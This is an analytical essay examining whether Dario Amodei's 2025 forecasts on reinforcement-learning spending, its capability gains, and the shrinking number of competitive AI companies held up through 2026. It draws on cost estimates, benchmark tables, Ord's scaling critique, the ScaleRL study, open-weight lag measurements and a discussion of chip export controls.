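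The figures don't separate RL from pretraining. But if the ratio of spending on final runs to other spending is the same for RL, a company that spends $100 million on one RL stage spends between $440 million and $1 billion on RL altogether. RL may well need more experiments than pretraining, as the developers of Olmo 3 found, which would raise the total. If all of this spending counts, the lower end of Amodei's forecast is easy to reach. Just 2% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute would have been $100 million, and the company was developing both o1 and o3 that year.

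OpenAI may therefore have been spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL before Amodei wrote that every company was spending little. He could have been wrong about a competitor, but it seems more likely that he meant the cost of a single model's RL stage, especially since his examples were $0.1 million and $1 million. If he did, the company-wide totals help explain where the money went but are weak evidence that his forecast was right.

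Compute is also only part of the cost. Pretraining could use text that already existed, but RL needs tasks whose results can be scored, and companies have to build most of them. Developers call a task's setting and scoring an environment. Kourabi and Patel describe one public effort to make coding environments from changes that programmers had submitted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It began with 450,000 changes and kept those where an automatic test failed before the change and passed after it, among other conditions, which left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in twenty. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

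Companies buy other environments ready-made. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 firms selling them. A working copy of a website, where a model can practise ordering food or filling in forms, often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. That comes to between a few million dollars and $20 million, and OpenAI can reuse the copies for later models.

Expert labour costs much more. Doctors, lawyers and bankers design tasks for their own fields and write the rules for grading them. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge, one of the larger firms supplying such experts, had annual revenue close to $1 billion. Its customers are mostly a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the largest buyers may each pay it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Not all of that work is for RL, since the experts also help test finished models.

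In September 2025, within eight months of Amodei's essay, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. This one report is the closest match to Amodei's "billions", but it describes a plan under discussion, and it is unclear whether Anthropic spent the money. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment firms and was often a new firm's first customer, though they thought OpenAI spent more on data overall.

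Better evidence may come from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that AI companies report how they allocate their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular reports from several companies could settle the question of company-wide spending if they list RL separately.

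### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei does not appear to have revised his forecast in 2026. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel early that year, he defended the claim that RL produces log-linear gains. The forecast depends on those gains, because companies have a reason to keep raising their RL budgets as long as they continue. He did not say how much Anthropic had raised its own budget.

On 30 November, 机器之心 reports, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment research. Four days later, Kaplan warned that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would turn to smaller, cheaper base models and train them with much more RL. Such an agreement could raise RL budgets to the levels Amodei predicted, though for a reason he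 did not have in mind in January 2025.

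## Did more spending bring large gains and shut out smaller companies?

Amodei's second claim was that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough to bring huge gains. His fourth was that soon few companies would be able to keep up. Rising budgets shut smaller companies out only if the extra money keeps buying gains that those companies can't get for less. Models kept improving through 2025 and 2026, although RL compute was only part of the reason. But on general benchmarks, the best Chinese open model of late 2026 was no further behind the leaders than R1 had been.

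### Gains without better pretraining

The clearest evidence of gains comes from comparing models that were equally good at predicting text. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, the difference came from something the company did after pretraining.

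机器之心 reproduces the figures from Kaplan's charts. The scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
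| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor. OpenAI gained 15.5 points by turning GPT-4o into o1, but only 10 by improving pretraining in GPT-4.5. These are large gains. For comparison, Anthropic gained 9.5 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in 2026.

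OpenAI's models also give a rough idea of how scores rose with RL compute. o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. On the chart from o3's launch, o1's training covers about a thousandfold range of compute, so that gain comes to about 5 points for each tenfold increase. o3 had ten times o1's RL compute and scored 6.5 points more than o1. The gains had apparently not begun to shrink by o3, though this is very little data.

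None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL compute. Companies also fine-tune models on worked examples after pretraining and improve their algorithms and training tasks. Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points before Anthropic had released any reasoning model. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which cost more to produce.

The comparison gets harder in 2026, because pretraining improved too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2. The comparison is also difficult over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.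 But OpenAI did not release its preview of o1 until September, so if the April date is right, something else started the acceleration.

### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that most of the apparent benefit of RL comes from longer answers. He estimates that the RL stage of the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training. It taught the models to make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long, and the company pays for those extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

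Ord tried to separate the two effects in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming Anthropic had built it from Claude 3.6. He estimated how much better than 3.6 it would do if its answers were equally short, and attributed the rest of the improvement to its longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points |
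| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points |

This doesn't refute Amodei's second claim. Claude 3.6 had not been trained to use such long chains of thought, so it could not have gained those 45 points just by writing more. A cheap RL stage made the whole gain possible, but the training budget leaves out the cost of generating the longer chains of thought.

Ord also argues that RL compute scales poorly. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME. Letting the model think for about 100 times as long raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart seemed to confirm this, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

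Both RL charts imply a gain of about 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is not far from the 20 in Amodei's illustration of the scaling law. Ord and Amodei broadly agree about the shape of the curve, but Ord worries about the compute needed to continue along it. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. The second makes RL equal to pretraining and raises the total by 82%. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, for perhaps the same 16 points. Ord thought xAI's RL compute had matched its pretraining compute with Grok 4, and in October 2025 he wrote that the other leading companies were probably not far off.

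On this view, Amodei was right that the cheap gains were temporary. He expected the companies with the most money to pull ahead once those gains ran out, whereas Ord expected everyone to get less progress from adding compute.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed that RL gains come largely through longer answers but thought Ord had drawn overly strong conclusions from limited data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had estimated slopes from only a few points. RL had probably also become more efficient. It was a small part of OpenAI's costs at the time of o1 and o3, so the company had little reason to economise. Developers had since found better algorithms and built more varied tasks.

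Epoch AI also replied that the cost of reaching a given result falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the result still cost about a third as much. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that cost $50,000 might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautioned that the trend might slow, since very small models may never become good agents.

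A company willing to be a year behind gets most of the price reduction, but one that wants the best model today still pays the high initial price Ord describes. This counts against the fourth claim.

### A curve with a ceiling

The most careful public study of RL scaling is the one by Khatri and colleagues, who call their training recipe ScaleRL. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, using 48 problems and 16 attempts at each in every step. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training and regularly measured how often the model solved them. Then they fitted this curve:

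R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

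If B is 1, for example, a run that uses a hundredth of C_mid gets 1% of the possible gain, and the next four tenfold increases in compute raise that to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. But in Amodei's general picture of scaling, each tenfold increase adds another 20 percentage points. The two patterns look similar near the middle of the S-shaped curve, where it is nearly straight. This may be why Amodei could report steady log-linear gains at Anthropic in early 2026 without contradicting the study.

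The ceiling applies only to one model trained on one set of problems, and no pass rate can exceed 100%. To make further gains, a company can add harder tasks or start from a better pretrained model, and a larger model in the study reached a higher ceiling. But using more compute to train the same model on the same tasks eventually yields almost no improvement.

For smaller companies, the more important finding is that different recipes have different performance ceilings. Many of the choices the researchers tested, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, but others changed how high the ceiling was. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and using a different formula for turning rewards into updates also raised it. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long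 ones. A company whose recipe has a lower ceiling may therefore be unable to catch up with a smaller rival by spending more.

Good training recipes also spread easily. The precision fix came from MiniMax, which had published it with M1, a model whose RL stage cost about half a million dollars. The study is only a guide to frontier training, since its main model was small and most of its tasks were math problems.

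### How far behind the followers were

If Amodei's fourth claim was right, the gap between the leaders and everyone else should have widened after January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run them. For each one, he found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and he defined the lag as the time between the two releases.

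| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at release, measured from the o1 preview of September 2024. Moonshot, another Chinese company, was closer to the frontier when it released each of its 2026 models. Lags at release understate how far behind a company usually is, because they grow until its next model comes out, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon has far more money than Moonshot but was nearly twice as far behind on that date, so wealth alone doesn't explain which companies keep up.

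Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The gap is wider on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, where the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for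 the top US models. A model that looks three months behind on a general index can evidently be much further behind on a demanding skill.

The public comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 174.6 on Anthropic's index. Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model, scored 179.4, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3. If Kimi also matched Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's index, it would be about 5 points behind Fable 5.2 and 12 behind the unreleased model.

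Whether the fourth claim held up depends on what counts as a good reasoning model. It clearly failed if "good" means meeting a fixed standard, such as R1's own level. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Xiaomi spent only $2.6 million on the RL stage of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The claim also failed if "good" means close to the best public model, since the gap had not widened after 22 months. Amodei would have been right only if "good" meant matching the very best models, a standard R1 had not clearly met either.

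### Why followers stayed close

A company with a much smaller budget than the leader's needs some advantage besides falling costs to stay only three months behind. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a company that reaches a given level of ability three months after the leader pays about 70% of what the leader paid, and one that reaches it six months after pays half. If costs fall tenfold a year, those shares drop to 56% and 32%.

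The most obvious shortcut for followers is distillation, which Nvidia used when it trained its model on R1's answers. R1 made this easier because it displayed its chain of thought, whereas OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer. Published recipes like MiniMax's also help, because followers can skip many of the failed experiments behind them.

Imitation may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI notes that models trained by imitation tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Kimi K3's weak result on hacking would fit that pattern, but it doesn't show how Moonshot trained the model.

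The lags also don't show how much companies spent to keep up. Kimi K3 is a very large model, and Moonshot may have spent heavily on it. Amodei could have been right that staying near the frontier would become more expensive, and wrong mainly about how many companies would manage to pay for it or find a cheaper way.

### Chips and export controls

Amodei had used the crossover point to explain how R1 could be cheap while chips still mattered. That explanation looks weaker now that Chinese companies have kept pace for almost two years since he called the situation temporary. His broader case for export controls also rested on other arguments, and people can interpret the evidence from 2026 as for or against it.

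Those who think chips still decide the lead can point out that American companies have kept it. Even a short lead may matter if, as Amodei argued, AI systems will help build their successors and could turn a temporary advantage into a durable one. Chips also limit how many people can use a model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. If much of the benefit of RL comes from long answers, as Ord argues, a country short of chips will struggle to use its reasoning models widely even if it can train them.

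The opposing view is that efficiency has weakened the controls. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would need about 93 million hours to do 1e26 FLOP, so 43,000 of them could do it in 90 days. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips in January 2025, though some were weaker than the H100. Amodei wrote that he doubted the controls were ever meant to keep China from getting "a few tens of thousands of chips". Controls that only keep China from getting millions of chips would not prevent a training run of this size.

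Open weights weaken them further, because companies with chips elsewhere can run a Chinese model even when its developer can't supply it. Williams (2026) warned in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

The efficiency argument is persuasive about single training runs but much less so about a company's other uses of chips. A company with 43,000 H100s could train one such model in three months, but it would have none left for the experiments that come first or for serving customers afterward. Controls probably slow Chinese companies most in those two activities. The size of the slowdown is unknown because the measured gap of a few months already includes the effect of the controls and might have been smaller or nonexistent without them.
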